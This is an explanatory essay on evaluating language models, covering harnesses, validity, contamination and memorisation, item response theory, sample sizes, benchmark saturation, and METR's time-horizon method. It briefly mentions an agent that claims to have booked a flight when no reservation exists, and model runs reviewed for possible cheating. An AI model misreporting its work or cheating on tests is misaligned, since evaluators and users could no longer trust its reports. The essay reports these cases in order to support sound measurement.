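# What makes a good evaluation of language models: difficulty, generalisability and the risk of memorisation

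## What is an evaluation of a language model meant to show?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Chatbots run on such models, as do AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. An evaluation gives a language model tasks, grades its answers and reports a score. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a grading rule, which lets different people compare models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to choose between methods, and government institutes run evaluations to judge whether a model could help someone do harm.

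An evaluation is meant to show what a model can do, but the score alone does not settle that. Suppose two students each get 92% on an exam, one by working out every answer and the other by using a stolen answer key. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) use this example in *Benchmark Contamination* to argue that a score means little until one knows how the exam was run. Language models are harder to judge because outsiders usually cannot inspect what a model read in training. By their count, at least five things jointly produce a score: the model, the software around it, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance, the sample of tasks, and whether the answers had leaked. Leaderboards usually show only the model and the score.

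### From question to conclusion

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* follows GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, from start to finish. A harness, meaning all the software around the model during the test (prompts, tools, memory, number of attempts, budget), adds instructions to each question, or item, before sending it to the model. Even for a test this simple, testers use different instructions. One library from OpenAI tells the model to end with the word "Answer" and a letter, while a library from the research group EleutherAI ends by inviting the model to think step by step and prescribes no format. The libraries also differ in temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is.

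The model then writes its answer, and a grader picks out the letter and compares it with the answer key. The four options are there largely to make grading easier. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a correct free answer can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for recognising when two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple choice avoids this problem. If the answer is code, a tester can run it to see whether it works. For other free answers, the tester has to pay human graders or trust a model to do the grading.

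Finally, the software combines the results into a score. If the model gets k of n items right, the score is p = k/n. If the items are treated as a random sample from a larger pool of possible questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 77% on 198 items, this is 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. Epoch AI ran one open model under several prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce. Concluding from such a score that the model is good at graduate-level science is a further inference, which the software does not check.

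The harness matters far more for agents, because it also determines which tools the model has. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public code repositories, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent evaluation as a test of the model and its harness working together. It also separates the transcript (the full record of an attempt) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards), since an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

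The score also depends on the rule for combining attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds on each task three times in four, and each attempt is independent. If at least one success in three tries counts as a pass, its score is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. If all three must succeed, it is 0.75³, or 42%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures whether the agent can complete a task within three tries, while the second measures how consistently it does so.

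### Validity and contamination

The target capability, which psychologists call a construct, is the ability that evaluators set out to measure. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same score of 92% can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. In Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, the evaluation team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, suggests the more honest claim that a model is the best on these samples of this task, which we hope stand in for the capability.

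A score can be misleading in several ways. The items may contain a shortcut, a feature that a model can use to predict the right answer without having the target capability, as when the longest option tends to be correct. A broken grader may fail good answers. Such results, which come from the test's construction, grading or conditions, are called artefacts. Even a score that is accurate for the test items may not generalise, meaning it may not hold for cases that differ from those items.

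Discussions of leaked answers need to distinguish contamination, memorisation and inflation. Contamination means that the model was exposed, in training or during the test, to information that gives away answers. Memorisation means that the model has stored particular training material, which it can then reproduce or use instead of solving the item. Inflation is the part of a score that is due to contamination rather than the target capability. People confuse the three because they often occur together, but contamination does not always lead to memorisation, and memorisation does not always inflate the score.

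Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, showed this by contaminating models on purpose. They trained BERT, an early language model that is tiny by present standards, on Wikipedia text mixed with items from a benchmark that asks for the sentiment of a sentence on a five-step scale. The mixture included 1,000 test items with their correct labels and left out another 1,000. They measured memorisation by blanking out the label and comparing how often the model filled it in correctly for seen and unseen items. Then they trained the model on the task itself and measured the inflation on the leaked items as the difference between its scores on the two groups.

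With 200 copies of the leaked data in the training text, memorisation reached 60% and score inflation almost 40%. With 100 copies in ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15% and inflation under 1%, so the model had stored some of the labels but gained almost nothing from them. When the leaked items came early in training, inflation reached 17% and exceeded the measured memorisation, so the fill-in test had missed part of what the model retained. Magar and Schwartz warn that their figures may not carry over to larger models, but the distinction between memorising test data and scoring higher because of it does.

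*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a striking recent case of memorisation. It tested four public models by letting them keep generating text after they had answered a test item, and some wrote out other items from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, word for word and with the reference solutions. Its ordinary score on HumanEval was 100%, but this fell to 3.66% when reproduced items received no credit.

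The true inflation from the reproduced items lies somewhere between nothing and 96 points. A score of 3.66% is six problems out of 164, so the model solved all six of the problems it had not reproduced. It might have solved most of the others without relying on memory too, but six problems are too few to tell. Likewise, the average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.17 to 68.55, which takes the model from first place among the four to last, but this drop of 16.6 points is the most that the detected leaks could have contributed. Any leaks that the probe missed would add to that. The drop is still good reason not to trust the first place.

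Whether earlier exposure to the answers counts against a model's score depends on what the score is meant to show. Angulo and colleagues hold that prior access is contamination only when it lets the model reach the score by means other than the claimed capability. For example, a model that has read a published medical case may fairly use it in a test of medical knowledge, but having read it spoils a test of whether the model can diagnose unfamiliar patients.

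### What people do with the score

Ranking models is the least demanding use of a test. If leaked answers or an odd prompt raised every model's score by the same amount, the order would not change. *Position* (2025), a paper against using human exams to measure AI, accepts that benchmarks can rank models reliably even where they fail as measurements. Rebuilding a well-known test set produced large changes in individual scores, but the order of the models has stayed stable in many such comparisons. *Position* adds that stable rankings require models that learned from the same data. Commercial models do not meet this condition, and ERNIE's fall from first to last shows how much one model's exposure can matter.

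Tracking progress over years requires a test that stays the same and is hard enough for scores to keep rising. According to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, most benchmarks now saturate within months, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

Developers who steer a model's training repeatedly change one ingredient, train a small model and test it, so they need tests that are quick, cheap and not too noisy. Open Evals advises against lettered options in small early experiments, because models learn to handle that format late. It is better to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the full text of each answer. Developers of agents also keep two kinds of test, as Anthropic recommends. One starts with a low pass rate, to show what the agent could still improve. The other should stay near 100%, and a drop there means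 that a change has broken something.

Deciding whether a model is safe to release reverses some of these priorities. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends average accuracy for judging typical use and worst-case statistics for judging risk. Identical prompts make comparisons fair, but a prompt that suits a model badly is poor evidence of what the model could do with better prompting. It can lead evaluators to underestimate the model's abilities, which is the dangerous mistake in a safety decision.

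*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) states the general condition as a formula. Let E be the evidence a benchmark records about a system, and D the right action to take on that system, such as releasing it or holding it back. The benchmark suffices if some rule φ turns the evidence into the right action for every system: D = φ ∘ E. It fails if two systems with the same evidence require different actions. The two students are such a pair if the exam is for a medical licence. So nobody can certify a benchmark as sufficient in general, only for a given decision. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

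Biderman and colleagues observe that evaluations also serve as advertisements, a use that guidance documents tend not to mention. Developers have reason to pick tasks and prompts that make their models look good, and for models they never release, their own results are the only ones available.

### Three accounts of a good evaluation

*Successful language model evals*, an essay by Jason Wei, who was working at OpenAI in 2024, lists seven mistakes that keep evaluations from succeeding. An evaluation may have too few examples (Wei wants at least 1,000, perhaps more for multiple choice), contain errors, be too complicated when it should yield a single number, or take too much work to run. The task may not be meaningful. Recommending films, for example, was hard for models, but researchers learned nothing they cared about from testing it. The grading may also be unreliable, or models may saturate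 the evaluation too quickly. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a popular set of factual questions, because of errors in its answer key. Once GPT-4 had become good enough, an answer marked wrong was more often an error in the key than an error by the model.

Wei judges an evaluation's success by its adoption, meaning that breakthrough papers use it and the research community trusts it. Trust and the demand for a meaningful task both have something to do with validity, but a test could avoid all seven mistakes and still measure something other than what its name suggests.

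METR, an organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, wrote its *Desiderata* in the time of GPT-4 for people who wanted to contribute tasks. It asks for tasks that would take a human professional at least 6 hours, and some that would take over 20. The difficulty should come from ordinary work, such as messy data or a faulty Python installation, and the obstacles should vary so that one small improvement in the agent doesn't suddenly overcome them all. Solutions should not be public, so writing an interpreter for an obscure new programming language is a better task than writing one for Python, because models have probably been trained on the code of Python interpreters. Tasks should behave the same on every run, involve nothing harmful in the real world, and need little computing power. Scores should run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success. Answers should be hard to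 guess, so a forensic investigation should end with a random 10-character string, which is practically unguessable, rather than a yes-or-no question, which a guesser has an even chance of getting right. METR also wants tasks to be relevant to threats, so that success would be alarming or failure reassuring.

The third account comes from what benchmark builders do. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened them down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 benchmarks and coded each one. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare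 results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the decimal places in these percentages mean little. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

From this they drew up a checklist in eight parts:

1. Define the phenomenon.
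2. Measure it and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Admit the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, among other things with a held-out set, items that stay out of training data, usually because they stay private.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Argue for the benchmark's validity.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, and the three accounts differ on its value. Wei considers it a successful evaluation because every paper on step-by-step reasoning used it. Bean and colleagues find it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but note that it lacks a held-out set and an error analysis, and that a high score does not justify claims about logical reasoning in general. It would hardly meet METR's criteria, because the problems take a person minutes and the solutions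 are public. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of them. METR considers even the International Mathematical Olympiad a poor task, because success there may not indicate real-world ability, and would prefer a hard bug from somebody's own programming project. Wei, by contrast, counts exam problems among the things central to intelligence.

They disagree about size as well. Wei's 1,000 items suit a researcher who tracks a score during training and needs to know whether a change is real. By the formula above, a score of 77% has a 95% interval of under 3 points either way on 1,000 items, and about 12 on 50. Yet Anthropic tells teams that 20 to 50 tasks are enough when they start building an agent, because each change then has large effects. Adding items also reduces only the noise. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that forbids calculators, with numbers chosen to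 keep the arithmetic easy. However many such questions a benchmark contains, it will not predict how a model handles larger numbers, and a smaller sample that included them would be more useful. Bean and colleagues also want the components of an ability measured separately, which conflicts with Wei's preference for a single number, though one can report both.

Some of Wei's advice is out of date. Benchmarks used to be both easy to run and slow to saturate if they used short text questions that a program could grade and that experts still answered better than models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls that design obsolete and proposes giving up one of its features, for instance by setting longer tasks, which takes more time and money. This moves towards METR's position, but METR also asks for an even spread of difficulty, so that gradual gains by the models appear as gradual gains in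 the score. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the drawback of such a spread with a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Questions of about the same difficulty separate models near that level finely but are of little use elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely covers a wide range of ability, but leaves few questions at any one level, which makes the result noisier. METR accepts the noise because it wants warning of abilities that no model yet has.

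## How hard should the questions be?

A tester can calculate the trade-off between concentrating questions at one level of difficulty and spreading them over many, but only with a measure of difficulty. Evaluators use four measures, which do not always give the same result.

### Four measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is the share of people who answer it correctly. This share depends on who those people are, since a question about reaction mechanisms that 70% of organic chemists get right might stump nearly everyone else. It also can't distinguish between questions that nobody in the group can solve, because they all have a success rate of zero even if some are far harder than others.

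Task length has no upper limit, so people who test agents often record how long a skilled person needs for a task. But a long task is not always a hard one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide them up. Times can also hide failures. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that four engineers all finish in an hour can be given the same length as one that two finish in an hour and two never finish. Human times also don't always show how hard a task is for an agent. Some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics take people moments but are hard for AI agents, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, while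 agents quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

The share of models that fail an item measures how difficult it is for the systems under test, and calculating it requires no extra testing because the models have already been run. But this share changes with every release. An item that nine in ten models failed two years ago may now be failed by none. An item with a wrong answer key will also look like the hardest in the set.

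The remaining measure uses the pattern of the answers as well as their number. Suppose the weaker half of a group of models fails item A, and a random half fails item B. The failure rates are equal, but A is useful for ranking the models and B is nearly useless for this. Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed around school and aptitude tests, makes use of this difference. It estimates every model's ability and every item's difficulty together, by finding the values that best predict which models got which items right. This requires answers from a good number of models, and it doesn't explain why an item is hard. Stretching or shifting all the abilities and difficulties together also leaves the predictions unchanged, so a difficulty of 2 is meaningful only relative to other numbers on the same scale.

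### Item response theory

In a common version of the theory, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 95% when it is three units above.

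A second formula, a²P(1 − P), gives the information in an item, which is how much one answer helps us estimate a model's ability. The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, and it falls towards zero as that chance approaches 0 or 1. We therefore learn little about a model's ability from questions that are far too easy or far too hard for it.

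For example, two models with abilities of 1.0 and 1.5 might take three tests of 100 items each, with a = 1 for every item. All items have a difficulty of −2 in the easy test, 1.25 in the middle test and 4 in the hard test. If the models' true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Expected gap | Standard error of the gap |
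|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2) | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Middle (b = 1.25) | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 points | 7.0 points |
| Hard (b = 4) | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.8 points | 3.4 points |

The easy test has the smallest standard error, but near the ceiling the gap between the models shrinks faster than the noise. The expected gap is smaller than its standard error on the easy and hard tests, and 1.8 times as large on the middle test. If we repeated each comparison many times with fresh items and split ties evenly, the better model would come out ahead about 96% of the time on the middle test, 80% on the hard one and 75% on the easy one, compared with 50% by chance.

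The information formula leads to the same conclusion. For a model halfway between the two, each middle item provides 0.25 units of information, each hard item 0.056 and each easy item 0.036. Information adds up over items, so the easy test would need about seven times as many questions as the middle test to provide the same total information, and the hard test about four and a half times as many.

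A test on which every model scores near the maximum or near zero is a poor way to rank models, because their scores barely differ. A score of zero can still be useful in a safety decision. If a model fails all 100 items on a test, its true success rate on such items is probably below about 3%, which may be all that an evaluator worried about that ability needs to know.

Guessing makes things worse for hard multiple-choice tests. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a fuller version of the formula:

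P(correct) = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The added parameter c is the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. With four options and blind guessing, c is 0.25. For an item at exactly the model's level, the information formula then gives 0.15, compared with 0.25 when guessing can't succeed. A four-option test therefore needs about two-thirds more items than one with free-form answers. On items that are far too hard, every model scores near 25%, whether it knows a little or nothing.

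### One level or many?

The middle test is best only for the two models it targets. As a model's ability rises from −2 to 2 in steps of one, its expected score on that test goes up by 6 points, then 13, then 22, then 24. Someone watching a chart of these scores would conclude that progress was speeding up, although ability rose at a constant pace. Later, progress would seem to stall, because raising ability from 4 to 5 adds only 4 points.

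If the 100 items are instead spread evenly from −4 to 4, each of those steps from −2 to 2 adds 11 or 12 points, so steady progress produces steady gains in score. However, the spread test is less precise at an ability of 1.25, where it provides about 12 units of information against 25 for the middle test. That is about as precise as a well-aimed test of half the length. At an ability of −2 the spread test is more precise, with 11 units against fewer than 4.

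METR argues for spreading tasks evenly across difficulty levels. It warns that if they are bunched at two levels, progress could look very rapid, then stop for a long time, then become rapid again. Hard tasks are scarce, so METR collects those first, then makes easier variants by adding guidance or providing part of the solution.

Existing benchmarks have tended to be too easy. Zhou and colleagues fitted the fuller formula to the answers of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 well-known benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and GSM8K. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities above 3.0. With a = 1, a model two units above the hardest items would still get 88% of them right. These models are all old now, and newer ones will have widened the gap.

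They then tested whether fewer, better-chosen items could rank the models. Their reference was a ranking from public arenas, websites where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among the stronger models, the ranking from all the items scored 0.24 and the one from the 1,000 most informative items scored 0.90. Those values imply a comparison of only seven models, in which 20 of 21 pairs matched the reference order instead of 13, so the improvement is large but rests on few cases. Choosing the items with the highest discrimination worked badly because the strong models all got nearly the same score. Such items separate models sharply only near their own difficulty, and these ones separated the weak models from the strong ones.

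### How many items?

Even the middle test in the worked example is too short, because with 100 items the expected gap is 1.8 standard errors, just under the 1.96 usually needed for statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, a tester would need about 250 middle items, 1,120 hard ones or 1,760 easy ones.

Detecting a true difference of d between two models that score near p takes roughly 15.7 × p(1 − p)/d² items. At scores around 80%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,000 items, and a 2-point difference about 6,300. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so halving it means writing four times as many.

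Comparing two models item by item measures the gap between them more precisely without adding items. The formula treats the models as if they had answered separate sets of items, but they usually answer the same items and tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose that on 1,000 items one model scores 82% and another 80%. If the results are treated as separate sets, the gap of 2 points has a standard error of 1.75 points and could easily be due to chance. But suppose there are just 60 items that only one model answers correctly, 40 for the better model and 20 for the other. Calculated item by item, the standard error of the gap is under 0.8 points, and the difference is fairly convincing. This calculation requires the results for every item, which a table of overall scores does not contain.

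Ten questions about one passage, or ten variants of one programming task, provide less evidence than ten unrelated items, because a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several questions. If 100 items come in 20 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 33 independent items. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses a version of METR's task suite in which 228 tasks belong to 79 families. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

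Repeating a task that an agent always passes also adds no information. Testers repeat tasks because agents behave partly at random, and METR runs its agents six times on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, its GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

For 90 tasks that follow this pattern, with a 50% chance of success on each run of the mixed ones, one run per task gives a standard error of 5.3 points and six runs per task give 4.5. Running 540 different tasks once each would give 2.2. The extra runs help much more if the conclusion concerns only those 90 tasks, because the choice of tasks then adds no error. In that case, six runs cut the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.2.

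Nguyen and Fithian also found, across 26 models, that repeated runs of a model on the same task tended to have the same outcome. If runs were independent given the model and the length of the task, all the runs would agree in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, but they agreed in 83%.

### How fast do benchmarks saturate?

Epoch AI judges that most benchmarks now saturate within months, but that judgement does not specify how close the top scores must be for a benchmark to count as saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) judge closeness relative to statistical noise. They set the ceiling at the highest score that seems achievable on the benchmark, which may be below 100%. They describe a tie among the best models at a low level as stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. Saturation is not necessarily bad, since it may mean that models have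 mastered the task.

Saturation can be measured with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the gap's standard error. The index is 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly because developers often report them or researchers often cite them, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the index's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those had at least 0.9.

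The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on an unusual standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. This treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. If the first model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth scores 86%, the index is 0.79, well inside the "high" class. Under the ordinary formula, the same gap is 2.8 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. When they used the actual number of items, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class out of five. It is safer to conclude that the leading models are close together on many benchmarks than that they are indistinguishable.

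Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Some leaderboards also lacked the newest models, which could make an old benchmark look less saturated than it was. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more items mean a smaller standard error and a larger R. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to settle whether keeping a benchmark private helps.

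A second survey, *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 158 benchmarks collected from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. For each benchmark, it calculated how far the average score fell short of the maximum, giving stronger models more weight. The shortfall was 8% on GSM8K and 17% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest held early that year, it was already down to 11%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, it was 62%. These are averages over models of mixed strength, so the best models were closer to the maximum than the figures suggest.

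A benchmark can separate models well overall and still be nearly saturated. On Tau2-bench-Telecom, which simulates customer support, the surveyed models' scores were widely spread, and Zhu and colleagues rated it higher for discrimination than Humanity's Last Exam. But its shortfall was only 11%, so while it still distinguishes weak models from strong ones, it has little room left to distinguish the strongest from each other or from their successors.

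Scores on individual benchmarks have also risen quickly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that during 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to about 25%. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25%, and on GPQA Diamond it rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85%.

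Gaining a point on such scales can take a larger improvement in ability near the ends than in the middle. If all the items of a test had the same difficulty, going from 5% to 25% would take the same gain in ability as going from 75% to 95%, and more than twice the gain needed to go from 40% to 60%. A benchmark whose scores are rising slowly from 5% may therefore be only a couple of model generations from saturation, leaving its builders less time than they would expect from the low score.

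### METR's time horizon

Replacing a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one makes progress hard to track, because a score of 90% on the old test cannot be compared with 20% on the new one. METR proposes measuring ability in a unit that could be used for any test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

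To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish the task as quickly as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each task in the 228-task suite. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

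METR then runs the model on every task, with limits on time and on how much text it can generate. A program scores each run, and human reviewers check the runs in which the model may have cheated.

The next step is to fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success P from the human time t:

log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

This is the item response theory formula in another form, with α as ability, β as discrimination and log₂ t as difficulty. Item response theory normally estimates an item's difficulty from the models' answers, whereas METR bases it on t, the time people take to complete the task.

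The horizon is the time t at which the curve crosses 50%. The left side is zero there, so log₂ t = α/β. If α were 3.5 and β were 0.5 (invented numbers, with t in minutes), log₂ t would be 7 and the horizon would be 128 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is log 4, or 1.39, and the same curve gives a task of only 19 minutes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can reliably do two-hour tasks.

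Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR also warns that its hired professionals start each task without already knowing the project, like a new colleague or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

METR's well-known chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. The horizons are estimated without using the dates, so the steady growth is a finding, not an assumption. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By early 2026, the chart ran from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting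 harder to measure AI performance*).

#### At the edge of the suite

That last estimate had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact. The suite can saturate like any other benchmark, even though a scale measured in hours has no upper limit. From May 2026, METR labelled every measurement above 16 hours with that suite unreliable.

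The results for the most capable models depend on a handful of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late 2025, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models, so one or two more successes would lengthen a model's estimated time horizon considerably. In a study of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that leaving out the public tasks, some 15% of the suite, cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. Most of the drop came from removing the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and those scores seemed legitimate.

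Errors in the human times add a bias. Some of the longest recorded times will be too long by accident, and a model that solves one of those tasks gets too much credit. METR's study suggests that correcting for this might shorten the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample of people exceedingly small and biased. With about four attempts per task, the estimated time for each task is certainly rough. If everyone in the sample were slow by the same factor, all the time horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that differed between short and long tasks would change the trend too.

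When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models with published figures. The new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring about the method's stability, although the intervals were so wide that even large changes could fall within them.

#### What human time leaves unexplained

METR's method depends on the assumption that the time a task takes people tracks its difficulty for a model. The GPT-5 results show that this connection can be loose. Among tasks that take people a similar amount of time, the agent always passed a third and never passed another third.

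Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results. In their preferred analysis, difficulty consists of a part that depends on how long the task takes humans, a part shared by the task's family, and a remainder specific to the task. The part that depends on time can follow a flexible curve, whereas METR's fit requires a straight line.

They found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models well overall. A suite passes their test if time accounts for at least half of the variation in difficulty, so up to half can still have other causes. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are only slightly harder for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

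The flexible curve also predicted success better on task families that Nguyen and Fithian had kept out of the fit. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the straight line and the curve nearly coincided.

They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After they scaled and shifted these estimates to best fit METR's logarithmic horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So the chart probably orders the models well and shows real growth in ability on such tasks. The conversion into human minutes deserves less trust, especially in the flat stretch.

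The time a task takes a human is a weaker predictor of model success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and model success in understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by factors of ten or more across all valuable kinds of work.

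Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of work. Four people on one 30-hour task spend a total of three working weeks. To reduce the need for this, *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' answers, calibrates that scale on tasks with known human times, and then predicts the times for new benchmarks. But difficulty changes little between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a model's results can do little to distinguish a 5-minute task from a 25-minute one.

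#### The November 2026 version

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

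Longer tasks should help with the missing upper limit, provided there are enough of them and the human times are reliable. But a month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian warned that the relation between time and difficulty might not stay the same beyond the old suite's range, which ended at about 30 hours. If difficulty again barely increases with time over part of the longer range, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon a lot. If difficulty increases steeply, the horizon would hardly change even when models had improved.

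## When is a question hard for the wrong reason?

If the answer key of a history quiz dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067, everyone who correctly answers 1066 loses the point, and the question looks hard. Hard benchmarks for language models are especially prone to such errors because few people can check the answers.

### Faults that look like difficulty

One question in Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong answer key. It concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a second model drafts the next words and the main model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what share of the drafts the main model should accept if the same model plays both roles. The right answer is exactly 1, but the key put it below 1 because the question's writer was thinking of tiny numerical differences between the chip routines involved. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues,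 2026), a corrected edition of the exam, corrects the key.

Other questions have more than one defensible answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about metal fatigue that nobody can answer without assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that uses 1 million loses the mark even if its physics is sound.

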